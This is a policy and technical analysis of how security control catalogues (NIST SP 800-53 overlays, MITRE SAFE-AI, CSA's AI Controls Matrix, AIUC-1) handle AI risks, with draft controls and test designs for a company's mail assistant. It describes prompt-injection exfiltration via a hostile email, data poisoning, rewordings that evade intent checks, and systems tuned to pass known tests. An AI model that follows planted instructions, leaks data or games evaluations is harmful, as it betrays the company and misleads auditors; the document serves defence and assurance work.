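The AI Act is binding, but Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers have to make these systems accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. The systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers have to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

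- data poisoning, or manipulation of the training data
- model poisoning, or manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but a hostile email is an outsider's attempt to alter what a system does. Recovering training data fits under attacks on confidentiality. Sabotage in federated learning is harder to classify. A participant that trains on false examples is poisoning the data, but one that alters its update directly has manipulated neither the training data nor, on a narrow reading, a pre-trained component. The general duty to resist outsiders may not cover this case either if a court regards an enrolled participant as an insider. Article 15 does not address monitoring tool calls, although another article requires high-risk systems to keep event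 logs.

Article 15 leaves technical standards to define which measures are enough, and the cybersecurity standard is still a draft. According to *prEN 18282*, a listing by the standards distributor iTeh, the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational solution achieves a given goal. These criteria could supply the pass mark that AIS-09 lacks. Once the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. Until then, each provider has to show for itself that its measures are appropriate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

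The company's mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk unless the company used it for something like sorting job applications. OWASP also warns against using the Act as a guide to all of an organisation's risks, because the Act is about harm to people and society and does not cover the protection of company secrets, such as the supplier contract that the assistant sent to a stranger.

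## Should existing catalogues be adapted or new ones written?

Most of the gaps described so far only require adapting an existing control by explaining how it applies to AI. Federated learning and one part of prompt injection need new controls, but these can be added to an existing catalogue. Neither adapting controls nor adding new ones fixes a control that an attack can bypass.

NIST, MITRE, the US Defense Department and the Center for Internet Security have all chosen to adapt existing catalogues. NIST's project matters most because US federal agencies already have to use its catalogue, but the project is well behind schedule.

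### How NIST builds an overlay

In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), a set of overlays that would adapt SP 800-53 to different kinds of AI. In October 2026, NIST renamed them Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the executive order on terminology, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

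NIST's main argument for this approach in *COSAiS Use Cases* is that many organisations already implement SP 800-53 and have procedures for choosing and assessing its controls. An overlay can select from these controls, change their wording, add guidance and fill in values they leave blank, so the organisations can keep their procedures.

The outline that NIST published in January 2026 for predictive AI sets out the method:

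1. Map the attacks. NIST has a taxonomy of attacks on AI, which gives each type of attack a code. It matches the attacks and their known mitigations to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Identify what the organisation should already have. NIST assumes a moderate-impact system whose owner has implemented the whole moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to a particular use. The outline has two uses, predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants.

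An overlay can include controls that are already in the baseline. NIST works through eleven examples. Five are in the moderate baseline and need only an explanation of how they apply to AI, while the other six are additions to that baseline. NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements as candidates.

The assumption in step 2 suits the company's mail assistant, which is a moderate-impact system. It is a much worse fit for a small firm without a baseline, which would be adding AI safeguards to controls it doesn't have. NIST has asked reviewers for alternatives and plans to revisit the assumption.

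### What tailoring changes

The entry for AC-6, the least privilege control, shows how much detail NIST has in mind.

| Part of the entry | NIST's draft for AC-6 |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI life cycle | All stages |
| Assumption | The organisation may manage access to the AI system through its existing identity system |
| Change to the requirement | None |
| Change to the discussion | Least privilege covers models, pipelines and AI agents as well as people. Organisations consider giving each training pipeline and service its own identity, and limit service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources |
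| Relevant attacks | Two codes from the taxonomy |

NIST's entry closes part of the gap by giving assessors a reason to ask whether 40 assistants share one account. It does not explain what an agent's task requires when the agent chooses its own steps, but NIST wrote it for predictive AI and plans a separate volume for agents.

A bigger weakness is that NIST's eleven examples change the discussion of each control but not its requirement. The RA-5 example, on vulnerability scanning, also suggests a value for a parameter. Assessors test an implementation against the requirement, so a company could share one account among all its pipelines and still pass AC-6, having "considered" separate identities. NIST's format does allow changes to the requirement, and the examples are only illustrations, so the finished overlays may be stricter.

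NIST's draft tailors SC-7(10) in a more useful way. The control already calls for exfiltration tests, and the draft extends them to attackers who extract training data by using the deployed model. It also suggests basing the frequency of the tests on how sensitive the data is. A company that fine-tuned its assistant on staff email would then have a reason to test whether attacks on the model can extract those emails, as well as to watch its network. SC-7(10) is not in the moderate baseline, so many companies would be adding it for the first time.

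Adapting a control can also bring an old assumption into a system where it doesn't hold. For SI-3(8), which covers unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This may work for sensor readings in a fixed format, but in an overlay for generative AI it would repeat the comparison with SQL injection that the UK's NCSC warned against.

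### Five planned reports

NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of five reports. The table shows their status on December 2, 2026.

| Report | Subject | Target for the first draft | Published so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | April to June 2026 | Outline |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | April to June 2026 | Outline |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Later in 2026 or 2027 | No draft |
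| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Later in 2026 or 2027 | No draft |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | Later in 2026 or 2027 | No draft |

The timetable has slipped twice. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. Five months after that, the newest document on the project page was still the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

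For its mail assistant, the company would need the reports on generative AI and on agents, which are third and fifth in NIST's planned order. Predictive AI may be easier to start with, but prompt injection and unmonitored tool use mostly affect the systems NIST has left until later.

The taxonomy is changing too. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a new draft that concentrates on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. Comments are open until December 18. The January entries cite codes from the 2025 edition, so NIST will have to check them against the new draft. The delay may help the report on agents, since NIST can now map a much fuller list of attacks.

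NIST has also asked reviewers to point out gaps, including places where SP 800-53 needs a new control or enhancement. Their input matters because a mapping exercise can only match an attack to an existing control. Some omissions can be fixed without writing new controls. The 59 controls and enhancements in the outline don't include AC-24, which would require an access decision on each request, or IA-9, which would require an identity for each service. The report on agents could select both.

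### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes, such as detecting intrusions, that any organisation can aim for. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) applies those outcomes to AI, and the overlays are meant to supply the controls that achieve them.

NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile on December 16, 2025. The draft's tables cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025) reports that more than 6,500 people contributed. The draft drew over 1,400 comments. In mid-November 2026, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", and NIST had not published the next version.

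Some of those comments are about whether to use existing controls or write new ones. Where NIST found nothing specific to AI, it wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" in the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, gives the example of encryption, which is no different for a model's parameters than for other stored data. It also reports that participants consistently wanted NIST to build on existing practice. Others objected that language models face prompt attacks, parameter theft and training data risks that go beyond what standard controls cover.

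Both groups have a point, because encryption protects a stolen parameter file but does not stop an authorised user from extracting training data.

NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". This is more accurate because it reports only that NIST found no such considerations. But the accompanying definition would still describe an organisation's existing security programme as sufficient for AI, within acceptable risk. NIST passed over an alternative that would have reminded organisations to extend their safeguards to an AI system's outputs and actions. With the preferred wording, a reader could assume that an untested control is adequate.

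NIST has found a better compromise for supply chains. A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. Some commenters wanted a separate version for AI, and others considered the standards too immature. In a second *Discussion Essay* (May 2026), NIST proposed adding AI fields to the existing list, such as fine-tuning data, standing instructions, retrieval sources and evidence of which model is running. The last of these could help with a gap described earlier, that customers cannot verify which model answers their requests, but only if the provider supplies honest data.

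### Adaptations that are already available

MITRE published *SAFE-AI* in April 2025, before NIST began its overlays. Kressel and colleagues took their threats largely from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of techniques for attacking AI, and divided an AI system into four elements:

- the environment, meaning the network, computers and storage
- the platform, meaning the operating system, application and AI software
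- the model
- the data used to train and tune it.

For each threat, they describe the concern, list the relevant SP 800-53 controls for each element, and state the residual risk. They mark 100 controls as potentially affected by AI and give assessors a set of questions for each one. An assessor might ask about AC-6 several times in one system, because limiting access to a server is different from limiting access to training data.

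*SAFE-AI*, by Kressel and colleagues, leaves four of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process largely unchanged. Even in the preparation step, it adds to only four of eighteen tasks. An organisation that already follows the process can therefore start using *SAFE-AI* without retraining everyone or waiting for NIST.

Their entry on model poisoning shows the limits of the method. It describes a potentially very large attack surface but assigns only one control, SR-3, which covers supply chain processes. The twelve companies training a shared assistant could use SR-3 to justify vetting one another. SR-3 would not require them to limit the effect of a single update, and the mapping could not include a control that does, because SP 800-53 has none. The entry does include a warning that poisoning may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring, so the official who authorises the system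 can see that a risk remains.

The US Defense Department similarly published a guide in July 2025 on tailoring cybersecurity risk management for AI. This also suggests that large users of NIST's process would rather adjust it than run a separate one for AI.

The Center for Internet Security has adapted its shorter list, the CIS Controls. In April 2026 it released three companion guides, written with the security companies Astrix and Cequence. One covers language models, including prompts and leaks of sensitive information. Another covers agents and their access to company systems. The third covers the Model Context Protocol, including tool access, machine identities and audit trails.

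The Center for Internet Security promotes the guides as a way to secure AI "without adopting a new framework", but also says that traditional controls were never built to address these risks. Both statements can be true if the guides add enough detail. Astrix and Cequence sell products for securing agents, so they benefit when companies worry about machine identities, but their emphasis agrees with the government guidance on tool use. A separate guide for the protocol is useful because the connector between the agent and the mail system is easy to overlook.

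### The case for each approach

In their joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks. They reason that AI systems are IT systems. AI systems run on ordinary software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. As companies build AI into more of their work, AI risks become harder to separate from other risks.

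EchoLeak supports this argument because the data escaped through ordinary flaws in a link filter and a domain list. An AI team working separately from the network team might not have fixed either flaw.

The agencies also concede to the other side that standards for agents are immature and that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents.

Those who write separate catalogues, or add whole domains to existing ones, argue that some AI risks have no counterpart in conventional security. The Cloud Security Alliance's Model Security domain is one result. Federated learning supports this argument better than most of that domain does. A conventional catalogue has no reason to mention averaging model updates, and commentary on encryption would not lead an assessor to ask how the server calculates the average.

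The two camps differ little in practice. The Alliance's AI matrix and AIUC-1 both rely on existing security controls, and NIST has invited proposals for new ones. The camps still disagree about how many controls need new text and whether that text should be in a separate catalogue.

### Cost, audits and speed

A separate catalogue costs more mainly because assessors repeat work. Suppose a new AI catalogue has 60 controls, and 45 of them match controls that an assessor has already checked at the company. At four hours per control, a full audit takes 240 hours, and the assessor spends 180 of those repeating earlier checks. If an overlay instead adds the other 15 controls and changes 20 of the 45, the assessor has 35 controls to check, which takes 140 hours.

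The difference disappears if the new catalogue's auditor accepts existing evidence for the 25 unchanged controls. That requires a reliable crosswalk between the catalogues, and matched controls are often not equivalent. If an auditor accepts an old test of input validation as evidence about prompt injection, the company saves four hours but doesn't learn whether its system resists prompt injection.

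An overlay also helps only those who use the catalogue it is based on. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 would have to map NIST's overlay to that standard's controls before using it. A separate catalogue can serve organisations whichever framework they use, and a buyer can ask a supplier for one certificate. NIST confirms that its overlays are voluntary, so a buyer who wants a supplier to follow them will have to write them into the contract.

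Separate catalogues have been faster than NIST. The Alliance published its AI matrix in 2025 and revised it in June 2026, and AIUC-1 has quarterly updates. NIST had no draft overlay sixteen months after its concept paper. But MITRE and the Center for Internet Security adapted existing controls in that period or earlier, so adaptation is not slow in itself. NIST's delay probably has more to do with its process of taking one use case at a time and consulting publicly on each. That process has produced wide agreement that organisations want to build on what they have, but companies are deploying agents in the meantime.

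The company can tailor its own baseline now instead of waiting for NIST's overlays. It could take its list of affected controls from *SAFE-AI* and its guidance on agents from the Center for Internet Security, then compare the result with the overlays when they appear. But every company would do this slightly differently, which would make it harder for customers to compare companies.

### Which risks need new text

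The four kinds of gap call for different amounts of writing.

Existing controls that have not been tailored to generative AI need an overlay, and a new catalogue would only duplicate them. This is the most common case for tool use. For example, an overlay could require audit records under AU-3 to name both the agent and the employee.

Missing controls have to be written, but NIST can add them to SP 800-53 without a full revision, as it did in its August 2025 release on software updates. A new control enhancement would reach every organisation that uses the catalogue, although few would have to implement it until NIST or another authority put it in a baseline.

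Ineffective controls are the hardest to fix by changing a catalogue's text. Rewording SI-10 to mention prompts would not make input validation recognise every hostile sentence. The Alliance's AIS-15, on separating instructions from data, shows that writing a new control does not solve the problem either. In both cases, the useful text would require limits on what a successful attack can do and require testers to check those limits.

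Matters outside a framework's scope may need a separate document or a new part of an existing one. MeriTalk reports that NIST may split its incident response guide, SP 800-61, in two. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which can cause harm even when no one has breached a system. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) notes that the plan grew out of a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants.

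Applied to the four risks, this gives the following division:

| Risk | What tailoring can do | What needs new text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Restrict where an assistant can send data and what it can open (AC-4, AC-6, SC-7, SI-15) | A rule that reduces an agent's permissions after it reads untrusted content |
| Recovery of training data | Treat a trained model as a copy of its data (SI-12(3), SC-28), state the value of ε (SI-19(6)) and test for extraction (SC-7(10)) | Little or nothing |
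| Leakage and sabotage in federated learning | Treat updates as sensitive (SI-12(1)) and set terms for participants (CA-3, SR-4) | Secure aggregation, and a limit on each participant's influence |
| Unmonitored tool use | Check every call (AC-24), identify each agent (IA-9) and log both agent and employee (AU-3) | Little for the calls themselves, but incident plans need to cover harmful actions that no attacker caused |

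The entry for prompt injection is debatable, because NIST's information flow controls are broad enough that a determined assessor could read the new rule into AC-4. But an ordinary developer would not learn from AC-4 that opening a stranger's email should change what the assistant may do next, and developers will often omit a safeguard that depends on such a generous reading.

NIST also cannot write the two missing controls for federated learning separately, because secure aggregation conflicts with the simplest ways to limit a participant's influence. If NIST required both controls without explaining how to combine them, many federations would be unable to meet both.

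## How would a control for these risks be written and tested?

A control is assessable if two assessors examining the same system would normally reach the same verdict. It needs a named owner, a requirement that a company can fail, specific values, a test, evidence and a statement of residual risk. For AI systems, the test is the hardest part, because an assistant that resisted 300 attacks may still fail against the next one.

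### What makes a control assessable

Almost any company could claim to meet AIS-11, the AI Controls Matrix's one-line requirement to set security boundaries for agents. A claim such as "the assistant cannot open personnel files" is easier to assess, because a tester can disprove it by getting the assistant to open one.

NIST's format for overlay entries includes assumptions, parameter values, new wording and attack codes, but not an owner, a test or the residual risk. NIST publishes its assessment procedures separately, in SP 800-53A.

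AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* comes closer to a complete template. It is a July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It recommends recording the risk, the control, its owner, the test, the acceptance criterion, the evidence and the residual risk together. Its example is an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company using the agent shows its tool settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls, and an independent tester tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The company then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

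A control can be easy to assess and still achieve little. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies security programmes, requires a company to document, at least every six months and after any security incident involving the AI system, whether it needs further measures to protect training data against poisoning and similar attacks. The company must then implement the measures it considers necessary. An assessor can check the dates and documents, but a company that always decides it needs nothing more could pass.

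### A control for the mail assistant

The draft below is an illustration and does not come from any catalogue. NIST's catalogue has no rule that reduces an agent's permissions after it reads untrusted content, and the draft would add one to AC-4. Square brackets mark the values the company chooses.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Name | Sending after reading untrusted content |
| Extends | AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement |
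| Owner | [The head of the company's mail service, by name] |
| Requirement | Once the assistant has read untrusted content, no message leaves the company for the rest of the task unless a rule outside the model allows it |
| Untrusted content | [Anything written by someone outside the company, and anything the assistant saves after reading it] |
| Message | [Any data that leaves the company, including emails, calendar invitations, shared files and web requests] |
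| Rules that allow a message | [Either the recipient is an approved supplier who may already see every internal file that the assistant has opened in the task, or the employee has approved this exact message, its recipient and its attachments] |
| If the rule software fails | [Block the message] |
| Pass mark | [No leak in the route test, and none from 300 different hostile documents] |
| Retest | [Every three months, and after any change to the model, instructions, tools or rules] |
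| Evidence | [Test results, and logs from the rule software, file store and mail gateway, kept for 12 months] |
| Residual risk | An employee may approve a harmful message, an attacker may take over a supplier's account, a file may have the wrong access rights, and the control does not prevent harm inside the company |

Under these rules, the assistant can still tell a genuine supplier the delivery date in that supplier's own contract. It cannot send the contract to a stranger unless the employee approves the message. The definition of a message includes web requests because of EchoLeak.

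The test has three parts:

1. Testers replace the model with a script that tries to send a planted file by every available route. This shows whether the rule holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. The routes include approved services that can pass data on to other addresses.
2. Testers give the complete assistant 300 hostile documents. An attack succeeds if any of the planted file's contents reach an address that the testers control. Employees who do not know which messages are hostile decide on the requests for approval.
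3. Testers give the assistant 100 ordinary tasks and count how many messages the rule blocks or sends to an employee for approval. Without this step, an assistant that could never send anything would get a perfect result.

If the hostile email from the earlier example arrived, the logs might show this:

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 08:02:11 | Agent software | Task 4471 reads an email from outside the company, and the restriction starts |
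| 08:02:15 | File store | Task 4471 opens the supplier contract |
| 08:02:19 | Rule software | Task 4471 proposes a message to the stranger, no rule allows it, and the software refuses |
| 08:02 to 08:30 | Mail gateway | No outgoing message from task 4471 |

The assessor should start from the mail gateway's log, which the assistant cannot change, and look for a rule that allowed each outgoing message. A message that no rule allowed is a failure, even if it did no harm. The same check applies to web requests and shared files, in the logs of the systems that handle them.

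*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a way to make such records harder to falsify. When one agent passes work to another, the new permission includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the permission before it. An investigator can follow these links from an action back to the person who started the task, and changing an old record breaks the links after it. The links don't show actions that nobody recorded, so the company still needs the gateway's log.

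AIUC also advises companies to rely on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and approvals instead of the model's explanation of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took.

### Shorter drafts for the other risks

These drafts are also illustrations.

| Part | Leakage test before release | Limits on a federated server | Register of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends | SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration | CA-3, Information Exchange | AC-2, Account Management |
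| Owner | [Head of data protection] | [The federation's coordinator] | [Head of IT security] |
| Requirement | The company releases no model trained on [staff email] until it passes an extraction test | The server sees only totals from groups of at least [three] participants. No participant can push the combined update outside the range of the other groups' totals. Nobody joins before a check on [identity and security] | Every agent has its own identity and a register entry with its owner and permitted tools. Receiving systems refuse unregistered agents and log both the agent and the employee |
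| Test | Plant [100] invented records in the training data, then try to extract them | Try to reconstruct planted emails from what the server receives, and send extreme updates as a participant | Connect an unregistered agent to each system, then trace [59] logged actions back to a register entry and a request |
| Pass mark | [No planted record recovered] | [No planted email recovered, and no update outside the range] | [No connection accepted, and no untraceable action] |
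| Evidence | The test script, the results and a fingerprint of the model file | Group lists, server logs and records of each check on a participant | The register and the receiving systems' logs |
| Residual risk | A better attack may recover real records | Group totals may leak data, and saboteurs in different groups may work together | An agent that uses an employee's password may look like the employee |

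The planted records in the leakage test have to resemble real ones. If a typical email appears five times in the archive because people quote it in replies, a planted record that appears once will make the model look safer than it is. Testers also need the same access as users, so if users may fine-tune the model, testers should fine-tune it too. The company could add a separate test for membership inference.

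In the draft control for federated learning, the server takes the median of four group totals, as described earlier. One saboteur can corrupt one total, but the median stays within the range of the other three. This draft adds more to its parent control, CA-3, than the other drafts add to theirs, because CA-3 covers agreements between organisations but not how a server combines updates.

A company that uses the AI Controls Matrix could put the register under IAM-18, which covers agents' access to tools. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* matches IAM-18 and other controls to AC-2.

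### Testing a model is different from checking a setting

If an assessor finds that a database encrypts its files, they can expect it to encrypt the next file too. Software can sometimes check a fixed rule exhaustively. For example, Patil used a program that explored about 2.7 million possible states of a permission system and found no violation of its six rules. Patil notes that such guarantees depend on developers implementing the design correctly.

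Nobody can check every email that a language model might receive, and the same email can produce different actions on different runs. A test can therefore only estimate how often attacks succeed. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 attempts:

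p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. A test with no successes in 300 attempts is therefore consistent with up to about ten successes in 1,000 hostile documents. If that is too many for the company, it needs a test with more attempts or a rule that limits the harm from each success.

The table shows how many independent attempts a test needs to support a given limit with 95% confidence.

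| Upper limit on the success rate | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The same calculation works for a sample of log entries. If the assessor picks 59 logged actions at random and can trace all of them, probably no more than about 5% of all the logged actions are untraceable.

The company has to choose the number of attempts and the pass mark before testing starts. If attacks succeed against an assistant 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-document test. If the company runs the test ten times with new documents and reports only the best result, that chance rises to about 40%. The evidence should therefore include every run.

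Fixing the attacks that worked is not enough either. In the earlier audit example, six of 200 hostile emails succeeded and the company blocked those six. To show that the assistant had improved in general, the company would have to test it with new emails.

A strict pass mark also fails many systems that meet the limit. An assistant against which attacks succeed 0.5% of the time, half the limit, would pass the 300-document test only about 22% of the time. The company could allow one or two successful attacks in a longer test, but each would still need to be investigated, since it may reveal a flaw that an attacker can use repeatedly.

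The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 30 attacks and reword each one ten times. If all ten versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts provide little more information than 30 would, and the upper limit is nearly 10% instead of 1%.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. A real attacker looks for one that works, then sends it again.

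Patil's results show how large the difference can be. The system combines a check on the intent of each request with fixed limits on the calls an agent may make and the types of output it may return. In a benchmark of 516 scenarios, none of the 150 attacks got past all three controls, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 2.5% for the attack success rate. In a separate stress test that used careful rewording, 20 of 23 attacks evaded the intent check. Those attacks would still face the fixed limits, so 20 of 23 is not the success rate against the whole system. But a company that relied only on the intent check would have learned very little from a clean score on familiar attacks.

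The fixed limits held under stress testing, but an agent can still do harm with a call that the rules allow. Patil built both the system and the benchmark, so an outside team might find attacks that neither covers.

For the mail assistant, the company should therefore give some testers the rules, show them why each attempt failed, and let them try again. It would then report how long they tried and what they found, such as "two experienced testers found no leak in 80 hours". The company can't convert that result into a success rate, but it is better evidence about a determined attacker than testing another 300 prepared documents. The route test also helps, because it assumes that the attacker already controls the model.

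### Retesting after a model changes

A test result applies only to the system that the testers attacked. If the supplier replaces the model, the 300-document result no longer supports any limit, even if the new model is better on average. The route test did not use the model, so it remains valid if nothing else has changed. This is a practical advantage of putting the rule outside the model.

AIUC lists changes that should lead a company to reassess an AI system. They include:

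- the model, its version, its fine-tuning or its safety settings
- the standing instructions, retrieval sources or filters
- the tools, permissions or approval thresholds
- the agent's memory or its ability to pass on work
- a serious incident, or a new type of threat.

AIUC generally prefers to repeat only the affected tests, provided that the company can show that the rest of the system has not changed.

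The AIUC-1 standard requires companies to define which changes need approval. Its examples include switching models, adding or removing safeguards, and a 10% change in test performance. The 10% threshold is too coarse for prompt injection. If the share of attacks that an assistant resists falls from 99.5% to 97%, the score changes by only about 2.5%, but six times as many attacks succeed.

In SP 800-53, the retest rule could go under CM-4, which requires an organisation to analyse the impact of changes before making them. This works only if the organisation knows about the change. It should use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and its contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates. It could also run a small set of test prompts every day, though an unannounced change might not affect the answers to those prompts.

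### How auditors test now

AIUC-1 has more frequent tests than the other schemes compared here. Besides the tool-call tests described earlier, its July 2026 release calls for adversarial testing at least quarterly. Companies must also test before deploying any change that needs formal approval. Accredited auditors examine the controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate.

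According to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional AIUC-1 accreditation, auditors review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. That many prompts could be enough to test for a low attack success rate, but only if many of them tested the same risk in different ways. AIUC-1's published requirements do not set a maximum success rate. They also make tamper-evident logs and a separate identity for each agent optional, so a certified agent might fail the draft register control.

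The AI Controls Matrix calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, and further assessments after significant changes. A company that builds its own assistant is an application provider under the matrix, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) give its auditor several useful steps:

- For AIS-11, ask for a list of each agent's roles, permitted actions and interfaces, then check that software enforces the limits.
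- For AIS-13, check the restrictions on network access and outgoing data, and read the reports of tests on the isolated environment.
- For AIS-15, try to confuse the application with false markers, unusual encodings and instructions inside data fields.

The steps for AIS-15 come closer to testing against a hostile email than the customer guidelines do, but they set no pass mark for these attacks. AIS-05 requires companies to have acceptance criteria for new systems and versions, but its audit steps only check that tests exist, somebody tracks the results and the company fixes the problems. An auditor could therefore accept a criterion of 5% at one company and 0.1% at another.

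HITRUST requires security assessments of an AI system, such as red teaming, at least annually, with attention to threats such as poisoning and model inversion. Annual testing is not enough for an assistant whose supplier updates the model every few months, unless each update also triggers a test.

### Can compliance pass for security?

A company can pass an audit and still have an insecure assistant. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains how this could happen under AIUC-1. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor, who may want repeat business. For some controls that depend on judgement, documents alone can be enough to pass.

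AIUC also has roles that can conflict. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC also helps a company find and fix gaps before testing it. The review of AIUC-1 compares this arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and issued inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

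AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents, but this incentive does not cover every harm. If an agent leaks the data of people who have no claim under the policy, AIUC may lose nothing. Premiums also come in before most losses occur, so a weak test could look profitable for several years.

AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says certificates should inform a company's judgement without replacing it. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". If many companies test their systems with the same set of attacks, they may all miss the same weakness, and an attacker who finds it can use it against all of them.

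More generally, an audit can answer the objection by requiring evidence that is hard to produce with paperwork alone. Under the draft control for the mail assistant, the assessor would need the test results and a rule for every message that left the company, not just a policy document. A buyer can ask a certified supplier for the same kind of detail: the exact agent and model version, the number of attacks, the number that succeeded, and the latest quarterly results. The certificate reflects only the annual audit.

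Companies could train or adjust their assistants to pass a known test. Testers should therefore keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly. They should also report what they did not test, so that the official who accepts the residual risk does not assume an assistant is secure because it passed a limited set of tests.
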